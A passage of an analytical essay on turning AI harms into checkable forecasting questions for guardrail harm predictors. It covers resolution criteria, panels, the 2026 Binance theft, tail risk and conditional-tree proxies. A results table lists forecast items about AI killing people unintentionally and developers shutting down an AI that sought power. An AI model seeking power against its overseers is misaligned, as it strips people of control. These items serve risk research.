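| Who decides | The person or body with the final say | The developer, or someone independent? |
| Annulment | When the question becomes void | What if nobody ever establishes the origin? |

Metaculus lets only its own administrators resolve questions, and it normally rejects any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Finding out who started an outbreak would take much longer, so a question about that would need to qualify for the platform's exception for important topics. Metaculus also strongly discourages changing a question once it is open, because people have already made forecasts based on the old wording.

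Some of the rules concern safety. Questions should not normally be about harmful acts, because someone with enough at stake might commit one in order to win. Moderators can make exceptions where the public interest is clear. Questions, public or private, should also not spread dangerous information. A mass-casualty question that named a particular virus and a way to spread it could break this rule.

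When a tournament annuls a question, nobody receives a score. Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, points out that this discourages forecasters, who may have spent days on the question. One prediction market, Augur, lets traders bet that a question will prove invalid, so a high price for that bet is a sign to others that the question may be flawed. Annulment does more harm when the question is about a rare catastrophe. If a developer has only one large outbreak in a century to learn from, annulling the question about it removes the most informative observation from the record.

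### How questions go wrong

In 2016 two people bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. Gil recounts that as the date approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant. One possible qualifier was a company's test kitchen that at first gave its food away. The two appointed an arbiter, who was still not certain of the decision after making it.

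Even when every term in a question is clear, the criteria may not cover what happens. Suppose a question resolves yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. An article might find that the software is better at transcribing business meetings but worse at nearly everything else. The question is underspecified because its criteria don't say how to resolve it when the result is mixed.

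A spurious resolution satisfies a question's wording but not its intention. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting team that Tetlock helped to lead, once used a question about deadly clashes in the South China Sea, where China and its neighbours have competing claims. In an adapted version, the question was whether any incident there would cause loss of life by 2018. If a warship had accidentally run over a fishing boat and killed someone, the answer would have been yes, even though the writers wanted to know about the risk of conflict between states.

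Later questions about the same sea show how writers close such gaps. Good Judgment Open's *Fareed Zakaria GPS asks* (2018) required a confrontation between the forces of China and another country, with at least one death among the military, militia or law enforcement of either side. Dead fishermen would no longer count unless they were militia members in disguise. Militia members had posed as fishermen before, according to the question's background. In another question, on China and the Philippines, Good Judgment Open accepts an accusation by a third member of the United Nations if it is unclear whether a group belonged to a country's forces. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked instead whether Chinese forces would fire on a vessel, and excluded ramming, water cannons and rubber bullets.

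The fourth failure is the trivial pathway, where the answer is correct but depends mostly on something nobody wanted to forecast. A question about when an AI program will beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds may depend more on whether any capable team tries than on how hard the game is. A forecast of recorded COVID-19 cases in early 2020 was partly a forecast of how quickly countries would roll out tests.

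Spurious resolutions and trivial pathways may do more damage to a harm predictor than ambiguity does. People notice an ambiguous question because they argue about it, but a question that resolves without dispute for the wrong reason is recorded like any other, and developers may then adjust the predictor to fit that result.

### Fixed rules or a panel

Tradesports, an early prediction market, offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left its airspace by a certain date. North Korea launched the missile, but the rules required confirmation from the U.S. Department of Defense. The department told the company that such details were a matter of national security, so the contract resolved as no. A Tradesports spokesman said traders were obliged to know the rules before they placed an order.

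The case for applying the rules even then is that everyone knows them in advance. Gil notes that when an arbiter has discretion, forecasters have to predict the arbiter's decision as well as the event, which is harder and less interesting. A corrupt arbiter could also bet on a question and then resolve it in their own favour. Fixed rules matter most when participants are strangers with no particular reason to trust the organisers or each other.

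A panel can judge outcomes that the question writers didn't foresee. For example, a question on whether the U.S. Congress will pass a certain numbered bill to restrict gun sales resolves as no if Congress passes the same text as part of a different bill. A panel that knew the question's purpose could resolve it as yes. This discretion is more valuable for longer-term questions, because agencies close or change their methods. Gil concludes that a looser question with a trusted arbiter may be better when tight wording would probably miss the question's purpose.

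A question can even ask forecasters to predict a panel's verdict. Tetlock describes a proposal by Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to ask forecasters whether a panel of experts will judge, at the end of 2016, that Russia has become more aggressive than it was in 2015. This question passes the clairvoyance test without defining "aggressive", because a clairvoyant could read the panel's conclusion. But the forecaster is predicting what experts will think, so if the experts share a blind spot, a forecaster who also has it will score well.

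Much also depends on who is on the panel. On the betting site Polymarket, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on disputed outcomes, including whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that people had traded $242 million on that question, while all UMA tokens were worth $95 million in total. The ten largest voters held tokens equal to about 30% of the average turnout. Critics feared that a few large holders could bet on an outcome and then vote for it.

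One compromise is to settle a question by its wording wherever that is clear, and to have a panel apply the question writer's stated intent to the cases the wording doesn't cover. People will sometimes disagree about what is clear, but there should be far fewer disputes than if a panel decided everything. A company that makes a guardrail should not choose the panel alone, since it would benefit from a finding that its system played no part in an attack. It would be safer for an outside body to appoint the members before any attack happens.

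### Did AI enable the Binance theft?

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Investigators soon had a detailed account of the theft, but experts disagreed about how much AI had mattered. The case is a good test of whether a forecasting question containing the words "enabled by AI" could be settled.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report. In June an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned whom he worked with. In September they contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and interviewed him several times for a job at a company that did not exist. They then asked him to download a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one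 of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and began emptying the wallets.

Whether AI enabled the $6.3 billion Binance theft depends on which AI counts. The answer is yes if any AI system counts, because the attackers used Binance's own AI tool, but unknown if they had to bring their own. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, infers from the speed of the theft that the hackers were at least using AI to improve their methods. Other experts agree, but Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, states that nobody has confirmed it, even though the headline presents it as fact. A question that depended on "credible reports that the attackers used AI" could therefore resolve as yes based on the headline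 and no based on the article.

A stricter reading would require AI agents to have carried out the theft, and Roberts says there is no evidence that they did. The strictest would require that the theft could not have succeeded without AI. Settling that would require knowing whether the attackers could have reached the last two developers another way. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that only the use of Binance's tool was new. He says of the other steps, "None of it required a model." But Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reports that another expert, Eric Schiffer, warned that the theft was a sign of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking".

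Officials named a culprit much sooner. The FBI blamed North Korea on the Saturday after the theft, as Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, although North Korea denied it. Governments want to identify a culprit because they can prosecute or sanction one. They have less reason to decide how much AI contributed, so a question writer can't count on an official source ever doing so.

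### Rewriting the mass-casualty question

Suppose a developer wants to know the probability of "an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack" in 2028. Turning this into a question that can be settled requires a series of choices, some of which another writer could reasonably make differently.

**Deaths.** "Casualties" usually includes the injured, whose number depends on who seeks treatment, so it is simpler to count only deaths. Setting the threshold at 100,000 deaths and counting only biological attacks keeps the question close to the one for which the expert panel gave a probability of 0.3%. In a large epidemic, confirmed deaths can be far below statistical estimates of the true toll, so the writer could specify the central estimate of the World Health Organization (WHO). Most victims of an attack in December would die the following year, so the writer could require the biological agent to be released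 during 2028 and count deaths until the end of 2029.

The word "attack" excludes accidents, so the probability should be lower than the panel's, which covered every human cause. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's South China Sea question excludes a shot reported as a warning, but counts one if the intent is disputed or unclear. That default works for a shooting because somebody certainly fired. An outbreak may involve no human act, so the same default would count a natural pandemic as an attack whenever governments disputed its origin. It is better to require a finding that a deliberate release was at least highly likely, which is the standard in RAND's question on engineered pathogens. An intention to make people ill should be enough, since few investigators could establish how many deaths an attacker had hoped for.

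The Binance theft gives a writer good reason to move AI's role into a second question, which applies only if an attack occurs. The second question could be whether, according to a court record or official report, an attacker got instructions or technical help with making, growing or spreading the agent from an AI system. Chat logs could be enough to settle that, and nobody would have to decide whether the attack would have failed without the help. The list of tasks matters because almost any attacker in 2028 will have used AI for something, even if only to translate a web page. With two questions, the developer can annul the one about AI and still score the one about the attack, which is also the one needed for the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues.

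The FBI closed its investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters in 2010. A question with a one-year deadline would probably miss the result of a similar investigation. Keeping the question open until the end of 2033 gives investigators five years. In most cases the developer would not have to wait that long, because the answer is already no if no new outbreak has killed 100,000 people by the end of 2029.

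The North Korean missile contract failed because it relied on a single source that would not comment. A question writer can instead accept several sources, such as a court, a United Nations investigation or a number of governments. Good Judgment Open's clause requires only one outside government, but accusations are easy to make, so requiring two that are not in conflict with the accused seems wise. If a government says it knows the cause but refuses to disclose it, and no other source settles the matter, annulling the question is probably better than resolving it as no, which would reward forecasters for underestimating the risk.

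The result might read as follows:

> Will anyone deliberately release a biological agent during 2028 (UTC) that kills at least 100,000 people by the end of 2029, according to the WHO's central estimate? The question resolves as yes if, by the end of 2033, a court, a UN investigation or two governments not in conflict with the accused publicly find that a release intended to cause illness or death was at least highly likely. If a government withholds evidence that would have settled the matter, and no other source settles it, a panel appointed in advance annuls the question. Otherwise it resolves as no. The panel also decides any case this wording does not cover.

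The new question is many times longer than the original phrase and no longer mentions AI. It still needs work. For example, it does not specify which estimate to use if the WHO publishes none, or how to settle the question if two governments report a deliberate release and two others deny it.

### Having AI write the questions

Testing a predictor takes hundreds of questions, and few organisations can take this much care over each one. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write the questions. The process started with 2,500 texts. Most were news articles, and the rest explained revenue forecasts for large American companies. For each text, an agent searched the web and proposed one to seven rough questions. Another agent added precise resolution criteria, which gave 14,073 drafts.

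Other agents then checked each draft. To be kept, a question needed the top rating for quality, lack of ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it later. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, about one draft in nine. They covered events between October and December 2025, such as drug approvals, court cases and hurricanes. In January 2026, three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and an agent based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 also assessed the 131 questions on which their answers differed.

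An experienced forecaster checked a random 100 of the questions by hand. Three should have been annulled because the necessary data were unavailable. A U.S. government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the named source did not publish the figures for the other two. The automatic system caught only one of the three. It also answered yes to one question that should have been no, and no to one that should have been yes, for a total of four errors. From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 3.9% of the questions need annulment and that the system resolves about 4.9% wrongly.

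They compare the first figure with Metaculus's annulment rate of about 8%. But the first figure comes from only 100 checked questions, and its plausible range runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates could be the same. Some Metaculus questions also stay open for ten years or more, which leaves more time for a source to disappear. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the generated questions and judged 8.1% too ambiguous or flawed to resolve and another 16.8% trivial or uninteresting.

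The agents had particular trouble establishing that something had not happened. A lack of news coverage is good evidence that a high-profile event did not happen, but it is weak evidence for a question such as whether the U.S. Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The answer to that question was in a database the agents could not easily search, and the Gemini agents got it wrong.

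The system's makers also wanted questions whose answers were uncertain. They originally planned to discard any with an estimated probability below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. At lower probabilities, even a small rate of wrong resolutions can produce more false events than real ones. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 questions about harms that each have a 0.3% chance of happening, and the resolver wrongly marks 1% of those that did not happen as "yes". The record would show about three real events and ten false ones. A perfectly calibrated predictor would seem to underestimate the risk more than fourfold, and one that always gave 1.3% would get a better score. A resolver is unlikely to record 100,000 deaths that never occurred, so for the largest harms most such errors would probably come from misjudging the cause.

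## What is lost when a harm is narrowed until it can be checked?

To turn "an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack" into a question a panel could settle, the question writer had to leave out chemical attacks, outbreaks that kill 90,000 people, and attacks that investigators cannot trace by the end of 2033. A predictor could do very well on the narrower question and still be badly wrong about the harms people originally had in mind.

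Tetlock's trade-off between rigor and relevance involves time as well as wording. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), points out that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to settle, while the relevance of questions that settle quickly is debatable. They imagine a world drifting unknowingly towards a war in the 2030s that will kill at least 600 million people. A tournament could track the probabilities of smaller events along the way, but this would help only if those events were precursors of the war.

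They propose a portfolio that combines questions that are easy to settle but may have little to do with the catastrophe with questions that are plainly about it but hard to settle. For the second kind, the organisers can at least score forecasters on how well they predict one another's estimates. A portfolio on outbreaks might include questions about the number of laboratory infections reported next year and the chance of a human-caused pandemic by 2050. Its designers would still need to know how much of the risk the checkable questions cover.

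### How much of the risk goes unchecked

If every event that fits the narrow definition also fits the broad one, then

P(broad) = P(narrow) + P(broad but not narrow)

Suppose the narrow event, an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths, has a probability of 0.3%, and harms outside its definition add 0.2%, for a total of 0.5%. Checking a predictor only on the narrow event leaves 40% of the risk unchecked, even if its calibration there is perfect. If the other harms instead added 1% and the predictor still put them at 0.2%, it would estimate the total at 0.5% when the true figure was 1.3%, and no score on the narrow event would reveal the error.

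Such losses can add up even when each condition excludes only a little of the risk. If a writer adds five conditions, and each keeps 90% of the risk left by the previous ones, the final question covers only 59% of the original risk.

A question can also have spurious resolutions, which count events that nobody meant to include. The sum then needs another term:

P(broad) = P(narrow) − P(narrow but not broad) + P(broad but not narrow)

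A narrow question can miss some events that count as the broad harm and include others that don't. If the missed events and the wrongly included ones are equally probable, the narrow question has exactly the same probability as the broad one, even though it may be largely about the wrong events.

Outcomes on the narrow question don't measure the risk it leaves out, no matter how many there are. A developer has to estimate that risk, for example by asking the same experts for the probabilities of both the narrow harm and the broad one. This estimate is as hard to check as the probability of the broad harm, but publishing it would at least show how much of the risk a good test result covers.

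### Harms that slip through and harmless requests that do not

In a refusal system, the gap in coverage can let dangerous answers through. Suppose someone asks for help with a nerve agent, and an answer would double the probability of the harms outside the narrow predicate from 0.2% to 0.4%, while the probability of the outbreak it covers stays at 0.3%. Under the narrow predicate, the log-odds don't rise, so the guardrail releases the answer whatever its threshold. Under the broad predicate, the probability rises from 0.5% to 0.7%, an increase of 0.34 in log-odds. An attacker who knew the narrow definition could also plan an attack that falls outside it.

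A broad predicate, such as "this answer contributes to harm from a pathogen", covers requests that nobody should refuse. A hospital planner may ask how fast measles spreads, and a student may ask why some viruses survive longer in cold air. Attackers could use either fact, so both answers would count as harmful on a loose enough reading of "contributes".

Harmless queries vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so the burden of false alarms can be enormous. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, use signal detection theory to show how many false alarms a forecaster of a given skill must accept to catch more real threats. On their curve for superforecasters, which is hypothetical but based on tournament results, catching 50% of real threats means false alarms in 16% of harmless cases. Catching 84% means false alarms in 50% of harmless cases, and catching 99% means false alarms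 in 90%.

If a harm predictor with the same skill faced a million queries, 100 of them dangerous, it would refuse about 160,000 harmless queries to stop 50 dangerous ones, and about 900,000 to stop 99. The tournament questions concerned events with probabilities between 10% and 90%, so the curve is only a rough guide to anything this rare. But it suggests that a developer can't rely on a broad definition and a low threshold if the predictor is poor at telling dangerous queries from harmless ones.

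Broadening the predicate can also make the guardrail less cautious. Suppose an answer doubles the probability of the outbreak, from 0.3% to 0.6%, and leaves the probability of the other harms at 0.2%. The rise is 0.70 on the narrow predicate but only 0.47 on the broad one, because the broad one includes the other harms in the starting risk. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would refuse under the narrow definition and answer under the broad one. Designers could run the check on several predicates and refuse if the rise on any of them is too large, though each extra predicate would add false alarms.

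### The size of the disaster

A question about whether an outbreak will kill at least 100,000 people resolves the same way if it kills 100,000 or 100 million. Taleb and Tetlock (2013) argued in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* that the loss varies in most real exposures, and that yes-or-no bets, which they called "binaries", capture these exposures poorly.

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) compares a bet on "disaster" to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill". It also describes how Morgan Stanley tried in 2007 to protect itself against a collapse in property prices. Predicting a "collapse" correctly was not enough, because the bank's position would gain from a mild fall and lose heavily from a severe one.

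The mathematical version of the objection appears in a later reply to Tetlock. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected loss from events above a threshold K as

G = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with x running from K upwards

Here P(x) is the probability of a loss greater than x. The first term is the expected loss if every disaster were exactly at the threshold. For an outbreak with a 0.3% annual chance of killing more than 100,000 people, this term is 300 expected deaths a year. The integral adds the expected deaths beyond the threshold, and its size depends on how quickly P(x) falls as outbreaks get larger.

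For many kinds of disaster, P(x) falls roughly as x raised to the power −α, where α is the tail index. If α is 2, an outbreak ten times as large is a hundred times as rare. If α is 0.5, it is only about three times as rare. Taleb and colleagues put the index for pandemics and wars "well below" 1, where the integral has no finite value unless something limits the loss. Stopping at a world population of eight billion gives these figures:

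| Tail index α | Yearly chance of over 100,000 deaths | Yearly chance of over a billion deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 1 in 33 billion | 600 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1 in 3.3 million | 3,700 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1 in 33,000 | 169,000 |

A forecaster who says 0.3% is perfectly calibrated in every row.

One remedy is to ask about several thresholds, for example 100,000, one million, ten million, 100 million and one billion deaths. Even these few questions can set useful limits on the expected loss, although Taleb objects that reproducing an open-ended loss exactly would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets. The limits exist because the probability of exceeding any size between two thresholds must lie between the probabilities at those thresholds. With α at 0.5, a correct answer to the 100,000-death question alone is compatible with anything from 300 to 24 million expected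 deaths a year, an 80,000-fold range. Correct answers to all five questions narrow this to between 39,000 and 334,000, less than a ninefold range.

The difficulty is getting correct answers. In this case, more than four-fifths of the expected deaths come from outbreaks that kill over a billion people. The probability of such an outbreak is 1 in 33,000 a year, and by the rule of three it would take about 100,000 years without one to rule out a risk that small. Using a series of thresholds therefore addresses the objection that one question ignores severity, but it makes the result depend mostly on the estimates with the least evidence.

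Taleb and colleagues go further and claim that skill at predicting P(K) provides no information about G. Their own formula shows that this is too strong, since the expected loss must be at least K × P(K). If the probability of the outbreak rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, that minimum rises from 300 deaths a year to 1,500. They are right that P(K) and the expected loss can move in opposite directions. For example, attackers might switch to pathogens that usually fail but occasionally spread worldwide, which could lower the chance of exceeding 100,000 deaths but raise the expected number.

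Tetlock and colleagues reply that they never meant their tournaments to measure the tails. The U.S. intelligence community wanted better answers to questions that would soon be settled. The organisers chose events that were neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, because people can show skill and improve on those. Tetlock and colleagues accept that work on extreme losses needs forecasts of the whole range of outcomes and a scoring rule such as the logarithmic score. They also concede that nobody knows how much their methods improve judgements of very rare events, and they expect the benefit to shrink as events get rarer.

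Their counter-argument is that people who reject such probabilities end up relying on them anyway. If nobody judged how likely a worst-case story was, anyone could veto any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, by telling one. This seems right for a guardrail, because a story can be invented to connect almost any chemistry question to a massacre, and a system that ignored probability would have to refuse nearly everything.

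The two sides also disagree about whether a better probability estimate changes what anyone does. Taleb and colleagues ask what difference it would make to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 was 10% rather than 1%. For a guardrail, a refinement matters if it moves the estimate across the threshold for refusal.

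Severity thresholds can also help the guardrail without anyone adding up expected deaths. Suppose an answer would help someone who could already kill 100,000 people to kill 100 million. The probability of at least 100,000 deaths would hardly change, but the probability of at least 100 million might rise tenfold. Under a rule based on log-odds, that would count as a rise of about 2.3, even if both probabilities were tiny. Designers could run the check at each level of severity if they can trust the predictor's ratios for events that rare.

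### Letting the predictor average over meanings

Designers could also leave the harm broad and make the predictor deal with the vagueness, which is the course Bengio and colleagues favour. Their term for what this requires is "semantic coverage". A predictor has it if it does not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement, unless the data logically justify doing so. The predictor handles any remaining ambiguity by giving each reading r of the harm a weight and averaging:

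P(H) = Σ wᵣ × P(H under reading r)

Suppose "mass-casualty attack" could mean at least 100 deaths or at least 100,000, and a predictor gives the two readings equal weight. It puts their probabilities at 2% and 0.3%, so its overall estimate is the average, 1.15%. An answer that makes either kind of attack more likely will raise this estimate, but perhaps not by much. If an answer doubles the probability of the larger attack to 0.6%, the average rises only to 1.3%, an increase of 0.12 in log-odds. An estimate for the larger attack alone would rise by 0.70.

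Scoring the average is harder than computing it, because the outcome can depend on the reading. A year without an attack counts as a no on both readings, and a year in which an attack kills 200,000 people counts as a yes on both. If an attack kills 2,000, the year counts as a yes on one reading and a no on the other. By the predictor's figures, 85% of the years with at least 100 deaths would be unclear in this way, so most of the years the developers could learn from would have no agreed outcome.

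The developers could ask a panel to choose a reading afterwards, but then the score would partly measure how well the predictor had guessed the panel's choice. They could also count the year as half a yes, but that would assume the readings deserve equal weight.

An average can also hide a serious disagreement. A second predictor might give the 100-death reading a weight of only 10% and a probability of 8.8%, and give the larger attack the same 0.3% probability as the first predictor. Its answer would also be 1.15%, although its probability for an attack that kills 100 people is more than four times the first predictor's.

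Separate estimates for each reading would expose this, and developers could score them as ordinary narrow questions. But developers can list only the readings they have thought of, and a broad predicate is attractive mainly because it might cover the others.

Some tests can check how a predictor interprets a statement before any attack happens. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking that estimates stay the same when a statement is paraphrased or translated, and that they are consistent across statements that contradict or imply one another. They assume that a predictor with enough data and computing power will have semantic coverage, partly because current language models already understand language well. They caution that this skill does not by itself guarantee that a statement refers to what its author intended. Passing all these tests would show only that the predictor understood the question.

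The guardrail and the test can use different definitions of harm. A developer could have the guardrail refuse requests based on a broad definition, score the predictor on narrow questions, and report how much of the broad harm those questions cover. The developer would then want questions that cover as much of that harm as possible.

### Clusters of warning signs

A proxy event can be checked and gives evidence about a catastrophe that cannot be checked in time. One proxy is rarely enough, so Karger and colleagues recommend using clusters of questions, each correlated strongly with the outcome of interest and weakly with the other questions. In an earlier exercise, experts tried to balance these two requirements when they nominated three early signs of a "4th Industrial Revolution", in which AI would cause major upheaval in white-collar work by about 2040.

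A standard formula from regression shows why overlap matters. If k indicators each have a correlation of r with the outcome and of ρ with one another, together they account for a share of its variance equal to

k × r² / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If an indicator's correlation with the outcome (r) is 0.4, it accounts for 16% of the variance in that outcome. Three such indicators account for 48% if they are uncorrelated with each other, but only 18% if each pair has a correlation of 0.8. Three questions about the price of synthetic DNA would probably be little better than one. Three questions covering prices, laboratory safety and terrorist recruitment might cover more of the ways an outbreak could start.

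Nobody can calculate these correlations for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there is no data. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster depends on the hunches of whoever chooses it, and that they have no objective way to ensure it is chosen well. They therefore proposed a more demanding method, the conditional tree, in which experts state how each warning sign would change their minds.

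### Conditional trees

A conditional tree starts with an event that could happen soon and branches on whether it does. Each branch leads to a later event and finally to the catastrophe. Every step has a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event given that another has happened. In an illustration by Karger and colleagues, the probability of economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI has become strong at software engineering by 2030 and 10% if it has not. In a deliberately bad tree, the first question is whether the Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, and the probability of rapid growth is 15% either way.

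They proposed grading each branching event by its "Evidence Ratio". This is the gap between the average forecasts on the two branches, divided by the sum of the typical disagreement among forecasters within a branch and a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the disagreement is about 10 percentage points, the software question scores roughly 3.5 and the baseball question scores zero.

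The ratio doesn't account for how likely the event is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise anyone's estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction, but Karger and colleagues put its probability below 1 in 100,000, so a forecaster who watched for it would almost certainly learn nothing. A naval skirmish that kills a few people in the South China Sea is much more likely, at perhaps 1% to 10%, but barely changes the long-run risk. A useful proxy falls between these two events in both probability and effect on the risk estimate.

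McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used a measure that takes both things into account. Let U be the catastrophe and c the proxy event. The value of information is

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D measures how far a belief moves from q to p, in units of logarithmic score. It has to count movement in both directions, because a coherent forecaster's upward and downward changes cancel on average. The forecaster's initial uncertainty about U is −P(U) × ln P(U) − P(not U) × ln P(not U). Dividing VOI by this amount gives the share of the uncertainty that the proxy should remove.

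One superforecaster in the study put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%. That forecaster gave a certain warning sign a 0.5% chance of occurring and said that it would raise the estimate to 10%. For the numbers to fit together, the estimate without the warning sign must be (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5%, or about 0.05%. The two values of D are then 0.367 and 0.00015, so

VOI = 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0020

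The initial uncertainty is 0.0079, so the proxy should remove about 25% of it, which is exceptionally high. If a proxy for the 0.3% outbreak had a 20% chance of happening and would double the risk, it would remove only about 1.5% of the uncertainty.

### What the interviews produced

McCaslin and colleagues studied extinction from AI, which they defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They asked which events, each at least 10% likely, would most change the person's estimate, usually at three successive dates before 2100. They also promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. The interview guide lets people think of the catastrophe in its everyday sense, since nobody will score a forecast of it. So a tree can end in a broad harm while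 every question leading to it is narrow.

A separate team turned the suggestions into 75 questions that could be settled. They looked for cases where each draft would wrongly resolve as yes or no, and adjusted thresholds that made either answer too unlikely. The questions still lost some of the suggestions' meaning. For example, one expert had suggested the arrival of an advanced AI that plans and is strategically aware, as Joe Carlsmith defines it. The finished question was whether Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that such an AI exists.

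Eight superforecasters then gave quick estimates, at about a minute per question, to narrow the list. They later spent longer on 13 of the questions and on ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The five highest-scoring interview questions and the two highest-scoring platform questions were:

| Question | Origin | Average share of uncertainty removed |
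|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the response does little to reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI keeps many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power | Interviews | 1.59% |
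| By 2030, experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible at fairly low cost | Interviews | 1.37% |
| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Before 2030, an AI passes the Turing test set for a bet between Kurzweil and Kapor | Platforms | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The platforms had not been trying to find informative questions, so the comparison mostly shows the benefit of looking for them deliberately.

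The ranking within the list is much less reliable. The 25% in the worked example came from the second question in the table, whose average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5% without that one superforecaster. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The initial screening may also have discarded good questions. McCaslin and colleagues kept one low-ranked question, about AI systems buying goods by themselves, to check the process, and a separate group of AI experts later rated it second among the questions for 2030.

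These experts often disagreed with the superforecasters about which questions would be informative. The question the experts found most informative was whether there would still be no aligned, human-level AI by 2070. It removed nearly 15% of their uncertainty but only 0.4% of the superforecasters'. The superforecasters treated a yes as slightly reassuring, perhaps because it might mean that nobody had built human-level AI at all. The pathogen question removed 1.37% of the superforecasters' uncertainty and 0.18% of the experts'. A developer who picks proxies by this measure is therefore choosing which group's views to test.

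Combinations of questions can be far more informative than single questions. Seven of the superforecasters gave estimates for all 16 combinations of four high-scoring questions. Their average estimate of extinction would rise from 0.94% to 6.21% if experts judged extinction-level pathogens feasible and AI had also killed a million people. But the 0.94% starting figure had been 0.25% in the main survey, and it rose mostly because two people changed their minds in the months between. With so few forecasters, that shift was larger than the effect of most of the proxies.

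The measure also depends entirely on what forecasters expect to believe. If they are wrong about how a warning sign relates to extinction, a question with a high score will mislead them. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the study, Will Aldred asked why experts thought extinction more likely after a warning shot. Such an event suggests that AI is dangerous, he wrote, but it could also reduce the risk by frightening governments and companies into acting. Similarly, a foiled attack with a pathogen would show that people are attempting such attacks, but it might also lead to controls on DNA synthesis that stop the next one. Before using a foiled attack as a proxy, a developer would have to decide whether it should raise or lower the estimate of a later catastrophe.

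## Can near misses and smaller attacks stand in for a catastrophe?

Nuclear regulators and terrorism researchers have used past events, whereas conditional trees rank warning signs by what forecasters expect to learn from them. The regulators study incidents that could have become meltdowns and estimate how close each one came. The researchers fit a curve to the death tolls of past attacks and extend it to larger ones. Both methods provide far more data than a record of catastrophes would, but they depend on an assumption about how small events relate to large ones.

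### How regulators score a near miss

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. A precursor is an incident that could have damaged a reactor's core if more had gone wrong. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, if something such as a loss of outside power disturbs a running plant, the staff calculate the probability of core damage given that disturbance and whatever else failed. If they find only broken equipment, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it was out of use.

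An incident generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. It is "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000. The lowest threshold can be higher for disturbances, which excludes routine shutdowns.

In August 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to both reactors at the North Anna plant in Virginia. One reactor's backup cooling pump was out of service for testing, and an emergency generator at the other then failed. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* gives the reactor without its backup pump a 3 in 10,000 chance of core damage.

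Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts ten precursors in 2024. Nine of them came from the 165 incident reports that plants filed that year. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of the 74 account for about 65% of the combined risk.

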